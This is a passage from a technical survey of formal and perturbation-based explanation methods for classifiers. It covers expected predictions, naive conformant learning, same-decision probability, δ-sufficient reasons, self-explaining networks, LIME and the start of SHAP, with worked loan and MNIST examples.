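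Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) prove in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that computing the average score of a logistic regression model is #P-hard, even when the features are independent and all inputs are equally likely. Their proof is a reduction from the problem of counting the ways to split a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums. Independence does make the average easy to compute for linear regression, decision trees and models that add up the outputs of many trees. Every input to a tree ends at exactly one leaf, so the average is the sum of each leaf's value times the probability of reaching it.

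To handle dependent features, Khosravi, Choi and colleagues (2019), in *On Tractable Computation of Expected Predictions*, build the predictor and the population model as circuits that split the features into the same nested groups. The average prediction can then be computed from averages over smaller and smaller groups, in time that grows with the product of the two circuits' sizes. The result is exact when the predictor outputs a plain number. It is only approximate for a classifier, which applies an S-curve to that number, because the average no longer breaks down in the same way.

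The removal rule also affects how hard feature scores are to compute. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) studies scores that combine the model's values for many sets of known features. If a dataset serves as the population, computing these scores exactly for a decision tree takes polynomial time with marginal removal but is NP-hard with conditional removal. For neural networks, the problem is hard even with a single baseline.

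Most people therefore estimate expected predictions, either by sampling from a model of the population or by training a second model on the classifier's scores. The second model takes only the known features as input, and the prediction that minimizes its squared error is the conditional average. Normally each set of known features needs its own second model, which is slow. In *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, Olsen and Christensen (2026) avoid the retraining with TabPFN, a network trained in advance on more than 100 million synthetic datasets. It takes the training data as part of its input and predicts without further fitting. In most of their comparisons it was the most accurate method, and in the others it was only slightly worse than the best and took a fraction of the time. They tested only datasets with few enough features to go through every feature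 set.

### Fitting a naive Bayes model to the classifier

Khosravi and colleagues take a different way out for logistic regression: they choose a population model that makes the average easy. Let P be a joint distribution over the features and the class, with c for the positive class and ¬c for the negative one. P conforms with the classifier if

P(c | x) = f(x) for every complete input x.

Suppose that we know some features y and lack the others, m. For a conforming P,

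P(c | y) = Σ P(m | y)·P(c | m, y) = Σ P(m | y)·f(m, y) = E(y).

The expected prediction is the probability of the positive class given the known feature values. If we can compute that probability quickly from P, we don't have to go through every way of filling in the missing values.

Naive Bayes does so because its features are independent within each class. The calculation is simplest in log-odds, the logarithm of a probability divided by its complement:

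log-odds of c given y = ln(P(c)/P(¬c)) + Σ ln(P(yᵢ | c)/P(yᵢ | ¬c)).

The first term is the starting point before we know any feature. Each known feature adds one term, and a missing feature adds nothing. *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2012) calls a feature's term its weight of evidence. *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019) proposes showing these weights to users, with positive values supporting the class and negative values opposing it.

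A logistic regression is also a sum in log-odds, w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. For yes-or-no features, the two sums agree on every complete input if each regression weight is

wᵢ = ln(P(xᵢ=1 | c)/P(xᵢ=1 | ¬c)) − ln(P(xᵢ=0 | c)/P(xᵢ=0 | ¬c))

and w₀ takes up the remaining constants. Every naive Bayes model therefore corresponds to exactly one logistic regression. The reverse does not hold, because a naive Bayes model on n features has 2n + 1 free parameters and a regression has only n + 1. Infinitely many naive Bayes models conform with the same regression.

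The paper's example is a regression with log-odds −1.16 + 2.23x₁ − 0.20x₂. Both of these populations conform with it, up to rounding:

| | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the positive class | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| x₁ = 1 in the positive class | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| x₁ = 1 in the negative class | 0.3 | 0.14 |
| x₂ = 1 in the positive class | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| x₂ = 1 in the negative class | 0.5 | 0.92 |

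The choice between them can change an explanation. An input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0 scores 0.24, a negative decision that the first feature supports and the second opposes. With only x₂ = 0 known, the expected prediction is 0.52 in the first population and 0.41 in the second. The sufficient explanation is therefore the first feature in one population and the empty set in the other. Testing the regression on complete inputs cannot show which explanation is right.

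Among all the naive Bayes models that conform with the regression, naive conformant learning picks the one that gives the observed feature values the highest probability. The regression already fixes the class probabilities for every complete input, so the fit needs no labels. The problem can be written as a geometric program, a type of optimisation over positive variables that becomes convex after a change of variables, so a solver can find the best model efficiently.

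Khosravi and colleagues tried two slower methods, EM and MICE, which also model the features when filling in missing values. EM had the second-worst cross entropy of all the methods, and MICE did about as well as mean filling when only 1% of the values were missing. They conclude that a good guess at the missing values is not enough if it ignores how the classifier will respond to them. They also compared their conforming model with an ordinary naive Bayes classifier. On four of the five datasets, the regression was more accurate than naive Bayes on complete inputs, and the conforming model kept that advantage until 40% of the features were missing.

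These results concern features that went missing at random. An explanation removes features selectively and usually keeps only a few, so it relies more on the population model.

The assumption of independence within classes is a severe restriction, and the loan model shows how it can fail. The lender's four scores fit a logistic regression exactly, with log-odds of −0.85 + 3.04·income − 1.35·loan. Because the weight on the loan is negative, loans must be rarer in the positive class in any conforming naive Bayes model. Learning that someone has a loan then always lowers the expected prediction, whereas in the actual population it raises the expected prediction from 0.5 to 0.64. No conforming naive Bayes model can describe these applicants, so the method would miss the association that made the explanation empty. Wang and colleagues later replaced naive Bayes with a more flexible population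 model.

### Flipping a feature and leaving it unknown

A regression weight gives the change in log-odds when a feature flips from 0 to 1. People often read the weight as the feature's importance, but it differs from the change in log-odds when the feature goes missing.

The first population in the table shows how the two relate. If x₁ is 1, its weight of evidence is ln(0.8/0.3) = 0.98, so removing it lowers the log-odds by 0.98. If x₁ is 0, its weight of evidence is ln(0.2/0.7) = −1.25, so removing it raises the log-odds by 1.25. Flipping the feature from 1 to 0 takes away the first term and puts in the second:

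ln(0.8/0.3) + ln(0.7/0.2) = 0.98 + 1.25 = 2.23,

which is the regression weight. The weight is the sum of the two removal effects, one for each value that the feature could have. Any one instance has only one of those values.

An input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 scores 0.70. Flipping x₁ lowers the score to 0.20, while removing x₁ lowers it only to 0.47. In the second population, the same weight splits into about 1.46 and 0.77. Flipping x₁ still gives 0.20, but removing it now gives 0.36. Both effects depend on the regression, but only the effect of removal also depends on the population.

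A feature's regression weight and the evidence its observed value provides can rank features differently. Suppose a classifier tells 5s from 3s, and one pixel is white in 99% of 5s and 90% of 3s. Its regression weight is ln(0.99/0.90) + ln(0.10/0.01), or about 2.4. Another pixel is white in 60% of 5s and 20% of 3s, which gives a weight of about 1.8. The first pixel has the larger weight, but in an image where both are white, it adds only 0.10 to the log-odds in favour of a 5, because it is white in nearly every image. The second pixel adds 1.10. Almost all of the first pixel's weight comes from the second term, about 2.3, which is the evidence for a 3 that a black value would provide.

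Sufficient explanations use the removal effects. With a conforming naive Bayes model, finding one doesn't require searching through subsets. The procedure starts with the log-odds given the opposing features, then adds the supporting features' weights of evidence, largest first, until the total crosses zero. No smaller set is sufficient, because each feature contributes the same amount regardless of which other features are known.

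That convenience has a drawback for images, where neighbouring pixels mostly carry the same information. A white pixel in the middle of a stroke adds little once we know that the pixels around it are white, so Zintgraf and colleagues reduced its score. Naive Bayes gives it the same weight of evidence whether or not we know its neighbours' values, so an explanation can include several redundant pixels from the same stroke.

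### Telling 3s from 5s

Khosravi and colleagues tried the method on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. They trained a logistic regression to tell 5s from 3s and printed four versions of each example: the full image, all its supporting pixels, a sufficient explanation with k pixels, and the k supporting pixels with the largest regression weights. Pixels outside an explanation appear in grey, and the others keep their own colour.

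In a correctly classified 5, the white pixels in the sufficient explanation trace parts of the 5. The explanation also contains black pixels, mainly where a 3 would have had ink, because the absence of a stroke can be strong evidence too. For example, if a pixel towards the upper right is white in 60% of 3s and only 5% of 5s, finding it black adds a weight of evidence of ln(0.95/0.40), or 0.87, to the log-odds in favour of a 5.

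With black as the baseline, the same pixel would seem to have no effect. Wang and colleagues also found black pixels in their explanations of the same two digits.

The misclassified images are perhaps more useful. One is a 3 that the regression labelled a 5. The white pixels in its explanation look like part of a 5, while the black pixels have the shape of a 3. The explanation shows both the 5-like stroke that the writer left and the lack of ink in places where the regression associates ink with a 3. It accounts for the label that the model gave, which is what someone looking for the source of an error needs.

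The pixels with the largest regression weights are a different set, as expected from the two-pixel calculation. Inverting their colour would change the score most, whether or not their actual colour is informative.

This evidence is all qualitative. Khosravi and colleagues offer the images as a proof of concept and discuss only a few. They did not measure how often the decision stays the same when other realistic pixels replace the grey ones, or test whether people who saw the explanations could predict the classifier's mistakes. They also made the comparison with regression weights by eye. The images show that black pixels can matter and that an explanation can make an error understandable, but not how often either happens.

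## Feature sets that keep the decision with high probability

The same-decision probability of a set of features is the chance that the decision stays the same when only those features are known and the rest follow the data distribution. Wang and colleagues, who revised the method of Khosravi and colleagues two years later, estimated it for their own explanations and proved a lower limit for it. With k for the known values and r for the rest, it equals

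Σ P(r | k), summed over every r for which d(k, r) = d(x).

For the approved loan applicant, the two quantities are:

| Features kept | Expected prediction | Same-decision probability |
|---|---|---|
| Income and loan | 0.70 | 1 |
| Income only | 0.72 | 1 |
| Loan only | 0.64 | 0.9 |
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.5 |

Choi, Xue and Darwiche introduced the same-decision probability in 2012. According to *On Robust Trimming of Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018), its original purpose was to decide when to stop collecting evidence. For example, if a doctor's test results so far have a same-decision probability of 0.98, running all the remaining tests would change the diagnosis in only 2% of cases.

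A set that guarantees the decision for every possible input has a same-decision probability of 1. A set can also have a probability of 1 without this guarantee, because the inputs that would change the decision may never occur. If all earlier lenders had required steady income, the loan alone would have a same-decision probability of 1, just as it became a sufficient reason once that rule was a constraint.

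### Counting decisions or averaging scores

The same-decision probability ignores how far each score is from the threshold. Suppose that, with one set of features fixed, nine in ten realistic applicants score 0.51 and the others score 0.05. The same-decision probability for an approval is 0.9, but the expected prediction is 0.46, which is below the threshold. If six in ten score 0.95 and the others 0.45, the same-decision probability is 0.6, but the expected prediction is 0.75. Someone who wants to know whether missing information could reverse the decision needs the same-decision probability, because the expected prediction also reflects how confident the model is.

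Wang and colleagues build their explanations on the expected prediction, partly for this reason and partly because it is often easier to compute. Even when a naive Bayes model serves as both the classifier and the population, computing the same-decision probability exactly is NP-hard, while the expected prediction can be computed with one short sum of log-odds terms.

The threshold causes the difficulty. The average score of a forest of decision trees is the sum of the average scores of its trees, so one can compute it one tree at a time. But the decision depends on whether the total score crosses the threshold, which no single tree determines.

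### A lower bound from the expected prediction

The expected prediction still says something about the same-decision probability. Let T be the threshold, E the expected prediction with some features fixed, and U the highest score that any input with those features can get. Wang and colleagues prove that, for a positive decision,

same-decision probability > (E − T) / (U − T).

To see why, let p be the same-decision probability. A share p of the realistic inputs keeps the decision, and each of these scores at most U. The remaining share, 1 − p, loses it, and each of these scores less than T. The average score is therefore

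E < p·U + (1 − p)·T = T + p·(U − T).

Subtracting T and dividing by U − T gives the bound. The strict inequality requires some chance of the opposite decision. If every input keeps the decision and scores exactly U, both sides equal 1. The same argument works for a negative decision, with the lowest possible score in place of the highest.

With only the loan fixed, E is 0.64 and U is 0.7, so the bound is 0.14/0.2 = 0.7. The true value is 0.9. The bound is lower because the proof treats declined applicants as scoring almost 0.5, when they actually score 0.1. No better bound is possible from E, U and the 0.5 threshold alone, because if 70% of loan holders scored 0.7 and the rest just under 0.5, the expected prediction would also be about 0.64, and the same-decision probability would be 0.7.

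Wang and colleagues argue that maximizing the expected prediction also maximizes a lower bound on the same-decision probability, but this is true only if U is the same for every set being compared. With only income fixed, U is 0.9 and the bound is 0.22/0.4 = 0.55. This is lower than the loan's bound of 0.7, even though income has the higher expected prediction and guarantees approval. Setting U to 0.9 for both sets ranks them correctly, with bounds of 0.55 for income and 0.35 for the loan, but weakens the loan's bound.

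### The best set of at most k features

Under the 2021 definition, a sufficient explanation is a set of at most k of the instance's features that gives the highest expected prediction, or the lowest if the decision is negative. If several sets tie, the one whose values are most common in the population is chosen. A set's values are always at least as common as those of any larger set that contains it, so this rule favours sets without spare features.

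For the loan applicant, the explanation is {income} whether k is 1 or 2, because adding the loan feature would lower the expected prediction from 0.72 to 0.70.

The 2019 definition held every opposing feature fixed, so its explanation for this applicant was empty. The new definition holds nothing fixed in advance, and opposing features tend to be left out because they usually lower the expectation. {income} explains the lender's approval much better than the empty set does.

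However, the applicant does not learn that the loan counted against the approval. The expected prediction given the explanation is also higher than the applicant's actual score, so the approval looks slightly safer than it was. An explanation can still include an opposing feature if that feature is good evidence for several supporting ones. For example, if having a loan implied a steady income, a long account history and a clean credit record, the loan could be the best single feature to include, even with a negative weight in the formula.

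The definition also does not require the winning set to reach the threshold. If k is 1 and a decision depends on many features together, the best single feature may leave the expected prediction on the wrong side of the threshold. Wang and colleagues note that one could instead require a given expected prediction and look for the simplest set that reaches it, but that this level is not always easy to choose.

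### Searching with a beam

Checking every set is out of the question for an image. There are more than 10⁵⁴ ways to choose 30 pixels out of 784. Wang and colleagues use beam search, which builds sets one feature at a time and keeps only the b most promising ones, the beam:

1. Start with the empty set.
2. Extend each set in the beam by one unused feature, in every possible way.
3. Compute the expected prediction and the probability of each new set, and keep the b sets with the highest expected predictions, using the probability to break ties.
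4. Update the best set found so far, then return to step 2 until the sets have k features.

With n features and a beam of width b, each round produces at most n·b new sets, so a search of k rounds evaluates at most n·k·b sets. For 784 pixels, 30 rounds and a beam of five, the maximum is 117,600 sets. On images of 3s and 5s, a search of this size took 347 seconds on average with 16 processor threads. A single run also gives the best set found at every size from 1 to k, so the user can see how much each additional pixel helps.

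The search can miss the best set. Suppose a model approves applicants whose answers to two yes-or-no questions match, and all four combinations are equally common. Knowing only one answer doesn't change the expected prediction, so a search with a narrow beam may discard both answers in the first round, even though together they determine the decision.

### What probabilistic circuits contribute

Every step of the search requires averages over a realistic population. Wang and colleagues model this population with a probabilistic circuit, which multiplies the distributions of single features that are independent within one part of the population and combines the parts by weighted addition.

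In the loan population, for example, everyone in one half has steady income, and each person there has a loan with probability 0.9. No one in the other half has steady income, and each person there has a loan with probability 0.1. The share of people with both steady income and a loan is 0.5 × 1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0 × 0.1 = 0.45, as in the original table. If income is unknown, its factor becomes 1 in both halves, and the share with a loan is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The calculation takes one pass through the circuit, however many features are missing.

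A naive Bayes population has the same form, but its two parts must be the classifier's two classes, so no naive Bayes model that agreed with the lender's scores could describe these applicants. A circuit can have any number of nested parts, and software can learn both its structure and its probabilities from data.

Circuits also work well with forests of decision trees, because a circuit gives the probability of reaching each leaf even when the features depend on each other.

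Wang and colleagues explain boosted forests whose output is in log-odds. The average log-odds can fall on one side of the decision threshold while the average score falls on the other. If three in ten people have log-odds of 4 and seven in ten have −1, the average log-odds is 0.5, which points to approval. But the average score is 0.48, which points to rejection, and the model declines seven in ten people.

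The circuit can also generate about 10,000 realistic inputs per second that share the known features. Wang and colleagues use such samples to estimate the same-decision probability of their explanations, and report high values even though the search maximizes a different quantity. Because the search and the estimate both rely on the same circuit, the estimate would not reveal an error in the population model.

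### Fixing the guarantee instead of the size

Another approach is to choose the level of certainty first and then look for a small set of features that reaches it. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) defines a δ-sufficient reason as a set of features that keeps the decision for at least a fraction δ of the inputs that agree with x on those features. With δ = 1, this is the strict guarantee that the decision holds for all such inputs.

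Giving up a little certainty can make a reason much shorter. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) describes a model with 1,000 yes-or-no features. The first has a weight of 1,000, the others have a weight of 1 each, and a positive decision requires a total of at least 1,250. For an input in which every feature is 1, a strict sufficient reason needs 251 features, the first and any 250 others. But if the other 999 are set by coin flips, their total is usually close to 500 and almost never below 250. The first feature alone therefore keeps the decision with a probability above 0.999999.

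That figure assumes that all inputs are equally likely, which may not be true of a real population. Arenas and colleagues make this assumption here, as does most of the theory of δ-sufficient reasons. If the 999 minor features are rare in practice, so that a typical person has only 100 of them, the first feature alone would usually lead to a negative decision.

### Why adding a feature can weaken the guarantee

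Adding features to a set never breaks a strict guarantee, and the deletion algorithm depends on this. But a new feature can break a probabilistic guarantee, for example when its value counts against the decision, because fixing that value removes the chance of a more favorable one.

Fixing a feature can also lower the guarantee when no feature counts against the decision by itself. Arenas and colleagues give the example of a decision tree over three yes-or-no features that rejects exactly the inputs with two 1s. The tree accepts the instance (1, 1, 1). With nothing fixed, it accepts five of the eight inputs, so the guarantee is 5/8. Fixing one feature at 1 leaves four inputs, two of which the tree accepts, so the guarantee falls to 1/2. It stays at 1/2 with two features fixed and rises to 1 with all three.

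Suppose we want a guarantee of 5/8. The deletion algorithm starts with all three features and tries to remove each one. Every removal lowers the guarantee to 1/2, so the algorithm returns all three features, even though the empty set would have been enough. The result is only locally minimal, which means that no single feature can be removed, although several together can.

Arenas and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds subset-minimal δ-sufficient reasons for decision trees, though the deletion algorithm finds subset-minimal strict reasons in polynomial time. Finding a smallest reason is hard for decision trees at every fixed δ. The difficulty is in the search, because checking one set in a tree only requires counting the inputs that reach each leaf.

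For neural networks, even checking whether a feature set keeps the decision with high probability is hard, and finding a smallest such set is NP^PP-hard. Problems in NP^PP combine a search over candidates with a count over possible inputs for each candidate. Koriche and colleagues list results showing that, for both networks and trees with d features, it is also NP-hard to find a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest size, for any α above 0. With 1,000 features and α = 0.1, that factor is about 500.

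These are worst-case results. Arenas and colleagues find practical instances that a logic solver can handle, and prove that subset-minimal reasons are easy to find for monotone trees, in which changing a feature from 0 to 1 never turns an acceptance into a rejection. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2022) accepts locally minimal sets, which the deletion algorithm finds in polynomial time for decision trees. In the paper's experiments, these sets were usually also subset-minimal.

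*MiSS* (2026), a method for classifiers of three-dimensional point clouds, assumes that adding parts of the input never breaks sufficiency. Under this assumption, removing one part at a time is enough to certify that a set is subset-minimal. The tree that rejects inputs with two 1s violates the assumption, so the certificate's reliability depends on the evidence that a given model satisfies it.

### Linear models

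Subercaseaux and colleagues avoided this hardness for linear models with binary features by showing that the order in which to add features is easy to find if all inputs are equally likely. A feature's score is the size of its weight, made positive if the feature's value supports the decision and negative if it opposes it. The best set of k features is the k with the highest scores.

One of their examples has weights (5, 1, −3, 2, −1), a threshold of 5 and the instance (1, 0, 0, 1, 1), which totals 6. The scores are 5, −1, 3, 2 and −1. With nothing fixed the guarantee is 1/4. It rises to 1/2 with the first feature, to 7/8 with the third added, and to 1 with the fourth. For δ = 0.8, the smallest reason therefore contains the first and third features. (Adding the fifth to the first would lower the guarantee from 1/2 to 3/8.)

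Computing each guarantee exactly remains hard. Random sampling gives a good estimate, but even a small error matters if the true guarantee is almost equal to δ. The method therefore replaces δ with a random value between δ − ε and δ + ε, which is unlikely to be very close to any guarantee the method has to check. A binary search then finds the smallest k whose guarantee reaches the new value.

Subercaseaux and colleagues argue that a bank customer who asks for 95% certainty will not mind getting 94.9997%. A bank that must not overstate its certainty can aim slightly above its target, but even a slightly higher guarantee can require many more features.

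The running time is polynomial, but with 500 features, ε = 0.1 and a 1% chance of failure, the formula requires more than 100 million samples at each step of the search. The proof also relies on every feature being 1 with the same probability, which is rare in real populations.

Koriche and colleagues call this the main positive result so far. Their own method works with any model and replaces the feature set with a weighted sum of at most k features that equals the model's output at x. They want the model to give nearly the same output on every random input with the same weighted sum. Finding the best such sum is still NP^PP-hard for neural networks, so they instead minimize the sum's ordinary error over all random inputs.

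The average error over all inputs limits the error of interest, which is the average error on inputs with the same weighted sum as x. Suppose each feature, coded as −1 or +1, flips independently with probability 12%. A random input then agrees with x on all five chosen features about 53% of the time, and when it does, the weighted sum of those features is the same as for x. Inputs with that sum therefore make up at least 53% of the total, so the average error on them is at most 1/0.53, or about 1.9, times the average error over all inputs. If every feature flips half the time, the factor is 32 and the limit is of little use.

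### Averaging over all inputs

The guarantee for one input can fall when a feature is added, but the average guarantee over the whole population cannot. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues prove this for any data distribution. The tree that rejects inputs with two 1s shows the difference:

| Features fixed | Guarantee for (1, 1, 1) | Average over all eight inputs |
|---|---|---|
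| None | 0.625 | 0.531 |
| One | 0.5 | 0.563 |
| Two | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

If the model accepts a fraction a of a group of inputs that share the fixed values, each accepted input has a guarantee of a and each rejected one has 1 − a, so the group's average guarantee is a² + (1 − a)². Fixing another feature splits the group into smaller ones. Some of these may have a more even mix of decisions, but because the formula is convex in a, the average guarantee over all the inputs in the original group never falls.

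The deletion algorithm therefore works again, finding a subset-minimal set for the average guarantee in polynomial time for decision trees with independent features. If a fixed dataset replaces the population, the algorithm also runs in polynomial time for any model that makes predictions quickly, including neural networks. Finding a subset-minimal set for a single input remains NP-hard for networks and forests, even with such a dataset.

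However, the set lists the features that are informative across the population and is the same for everyone, so it does not explain why one applicant was declined. The average guarantee also may not hold for that applicant. In the example, any two features reach an average guarantee of 0.625, but for (1, 1, 1) they give only 0.5. Using a dataset as the population also brings back the problem of exact measurements, because height alone gets a perfect guarantee if no two people in the data have the same height.

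### Networks that output their own explanation

A third response is to train the model so that its explanations are easy to find. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) give a network a second output that assigns each feature a number between 0 and 1. The features that get at least 0.5 form the explanation.

During training, each input goes through the network twice. The first pass produces a prediction and an explanation. The second pass keeps the features in the explanation and replaces the others. Training minimizes the sum of three terms: the error of the first prediction, the difference between the second prediction and the class predicted in the first pass, and the total of the numbers in the explanation. The second term pushes the network towards sufficient sets, and the third towards small ones.

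The replacement values determine what "sufficient" means. They can be a fixed baseline, random values or an adversarial attack, which searches within a small distance of the input for the changes most likely to alter the prediction. The results for images with adversarial changes and for text with random words were:

| Data | Features in the explanation | Explanations that passed the test | Change in accuracy |
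|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 1.42% | 99.28% | +0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photos) | 12.99% | 90.43% | −1.96% |
| ImageNet (photos) | 0.46% | 80.88% | −4.7% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 49.7% | 95.67% | −0.87% |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 53.69% | 95.35% | −0.61% |

Training takes about twice as long as usual, and even longer with adversarial changes, but producing each explanation then takes a millisecond or less. Two methods that search for a set after training took about two minutes and four minutes, respectively, per ImageNet photo.

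The training encourages sufficiency without guaranteeing it, and almost one in five ImageNet explanations failed. The text explanations are also long, containing about half of the words. With random replacement on MNIST, the explanations shrank to 0.65% of the image, or about five pixels, and 99.11% of them passed. But the random values came from a uniform distribution, so the test images were five pixels of a digit surrounded by noise, and the network had seen such images throughout its training. The result does not show that five pixels would be enough to tell one realistic digit from another.

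*Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (Bassan, Gur and colleagues, 2025) applied the same training to a network that predicts the next event in a company's records, such as the next step in a loan application. With a small penalty on size, between 61% and 81% of the explanations passed a test with random replacements across four datasets. Tuning over a wider range of penalties lowered the share to between 41% and 67%. With the small penalty, accuracy rose from a standard network's 0.669 to 0.730 on one dataset and fell slightly on the other three, with the largest drop from 0.755 to 0.714.

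All of these explanations describe a network trained to produce them. A lender that wants to explain decisions an existing model has already made cannot use this method, because the retrained network is a different model and may decide some applications differently.

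## Scoring features by perturbing the input: LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP need only a model's outputs on altered copies of an input. A lender that buys its scoring model from another company can therefore use them even if it can't see the model's parameters or retrain it. The lender sends the model altered copies of an application and records the scores. Both methods give each feature a number that is positive if the feature supports the class and negative if it counts against it.

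### Fitting a linear model around one instance

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME fits a simple model, the surrogate, to the classifier's scores on perturbations of one instance. The surrogate only has to be accurate near that instance. The procedure has five steps:

1. Describe the instance by components that a person can recognise, such as the words of an email, and write a 1 for each.
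2. Generate N perturbations by switching randomly chosen components to 0. The number of components to switch off is also random.
3. Turn each list of ones and zeros, z′, back into an ordinary input, z, and query the classifier for its score f(z).
4. Give each perturbation a weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the instance and σ is the kernel width.
5. Fit a linear model g with at most K nonzero coefficients to the weighted scores, and report the coefficients.

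The surrogate should minimise

Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g), summed over the perturbations,

where Ω(g) penalises complexity. Here it is zero for up to K nonzero coefficients and infinite for more. Finding the best K components exactly would take too long. LIME therefore chooses them with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then refits their weights by least squares.

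For the approved loan applicant, switching a feature "off" here means giving it the opposite value. The four possible copies score 0.7, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.3, and the lender's own formula fits all four exactly. An unregularised surrogate therefore gives income a weight of +0.6 and the loan a weight of −0.2, whatever the kernel width.

If K is 1, the surrogate can use only income. When all copies are weighted equally, it predicts 0.8 for those with steady income and 0.2 for the others, so it predicts 0.8 for an applicant to whom the classifier gives 0.7. The objective does not require the surrogate to match the classifier at the instance being explained.

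Even a rough surrogate can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, LIME gave large coefficients to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are unrelated to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The held-out posts came from the same source, so the accuracy figure could not reveal the problem.

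### What "off" means for text, images and tables

For text, switching a word off means deleting every occurrence of it or putting a placeholder in its place. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, use an earlier result about the value that each coefficient approaches with many perturbations and a wide kernel. For word j, it is

3 × (the average score when word j is kept − the mean of that average over all words).

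The factor of three compensates for the way LIME samples. Copies that keep word j tend to have few deletions, so they also keep about two thirds of the other words. Likewise, word j appears in about two thirds of the copies that keep some other word, only one third less than in the copies that keep word j itself.

Lopardo and colleagues applied this formula to a small attention-based text classifier. They found that a word's coefficient depends on the difference between the word's contribution and that of the placeholder in the same position. If the two contribute about equally, the word's coefficient is near zero, even if the word matters to the score. They recommend choosing the placeholder carefully.

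For images, LIME groups similar neighbouring pixels into patches (superpixels) and removes a patch by greying it out. This limits what LIME can explain. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", which cannot be explained by the presence or absence of patches.

Numerical features have no natural "off" value, so by default LIME sorts each one into four bins with equal shares of the training data, as *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) describes. A feature is "on" in a perturbation if its value falls in the same bin as the instance's value. If the instance's value is near the edge of a bin, a slight shift in the boundary can change how LIME encodes every perturbation.

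LIME's coefficients also depend on the number of bins. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) explains one prediction of a linear model with ten features, each spread evenly between −10 and 10. Going from four bins to five moved all the coefficients close to zero.

For a linear model, LIME's coefficient for a feature is proportional to the difference between the feature's average in the instance's bin and its average in the other bins. For example, if the feature's value is 1 and there are four bins, the value falls in the bin from 0 to 5, where the average is 2.5, compared with −0.8 in the other three. With five bins, it falls in the bin from −2 to 2, and the average is 0 both there and in the other four, so the coefficient is 0 even though the model uses the feature as before.

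### Kernel width and number of samples

*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) gives the default kernel width as ¾√n for n features. This gives a wide neighbourhood if D² is the number of features switched off. With 16 features, for example, the width is 3, and a copy with every feature switched off still has a weight of 0.17, compared with 1 for the instance.

For the loan model, the width made no difference because each feature has the same effect everywhere. It can make a large difference when features interact. Lundberg and Lee (2017), who introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, use a sickness score that is 2 for a patient with both fever and cough, 5 for a patient with only one of them and 0 for a patient with neither. For the patient with both, an unregularised surrogate fitted to all four combinations gives each symptom the following coefficient:

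| Kernel width | Coefficient of each symptom |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2.9 |
| 1.06 (default) | −0.7 |
| 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 3 | +0.8 |
| Very wide | +1.0 |

Near this patient, each symptom lowers the score by 3, since losing either one would raise it from 2 to 5. For a healthy person, gaining a symptom raises the score by 5. A narrow kernel mostly captures the first effect, and a very wide one averages the two. Each surrogate describes the model correctly for some neighbourhood, but a doctor who sees only the coefficient cannot tell which neighbourhood.

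*Regional Explanations* (2026) notes that the width is especially hard to tune when there are many features. Settings also vary a lot in practice. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026), for example, runs LIME with 200 perturbations and a width of 0.1, and adds random noise to the features instead of switching them off.

More perturbations reduce the random variation between runs but require more queries. On a laptop in 2016, explaining a prediction with 5,000 perturbations took less than three seconds for a forest of 1,000 trees, while explaining a large neural network's prediction for one image took about ten minutes. LIME's standard software also adds a ridge penalty, which shrinks the coefficients towards zero. The same penalty shrinks them more when there are fewer perturbations, or when the kernel gives most of the perturbations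 almost no weight. In the loan example, a penalty of 1 changes income's coefficient by less than 0.001 with 5,000 equally weighted perturbations.

In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) measured the cosine similarity between the coefficients from repeated runs, where 1 means the coefficients are proportional. Ordinary LIME scored at least 0.98 on all eight datasets, which suggests that random variation is a smaller problem than its reputation implies. However, weak features barely affect this measure. If one run gives two features coefficients of +0.60 and +0.02, and another gives +0.60 and −0.02, the similarity is still 0.998, although the second feature's coefficient has changed sign.

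Even when runs agree well, the explanation can still depend on the settings. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compares LIME explanations under different representations of numerical features, using 12 features and 5,000 perturbations. The coefficients changed, but the surrogate's R² (the share of the variation in the classifier's scores that it reproduces) hardly changed, so checking only the fit would not have revealed the difference.

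### Sharing out the score with Shapley values

SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. In another example from Lundberg and Lee, three men answer 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, and the team wins a dollar for each correct answer by its best member. If the first man joins before the second, he adds $5 and the second adds nothing. If the second man joins before the first, he adds $4 and the first adds $1. Each man's Shapley value is his average contribution over all joining orders, which comes to $3, $2 and $0 for the three men.

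For a classifier, the features are the members and the score is the prize. Let v(S) be the average score when only the features in S are known, and let M be the number of features. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|!·(M − |S| − 1)!/M! × [v(S with i) − v(S)], summed over every set S without i.

The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

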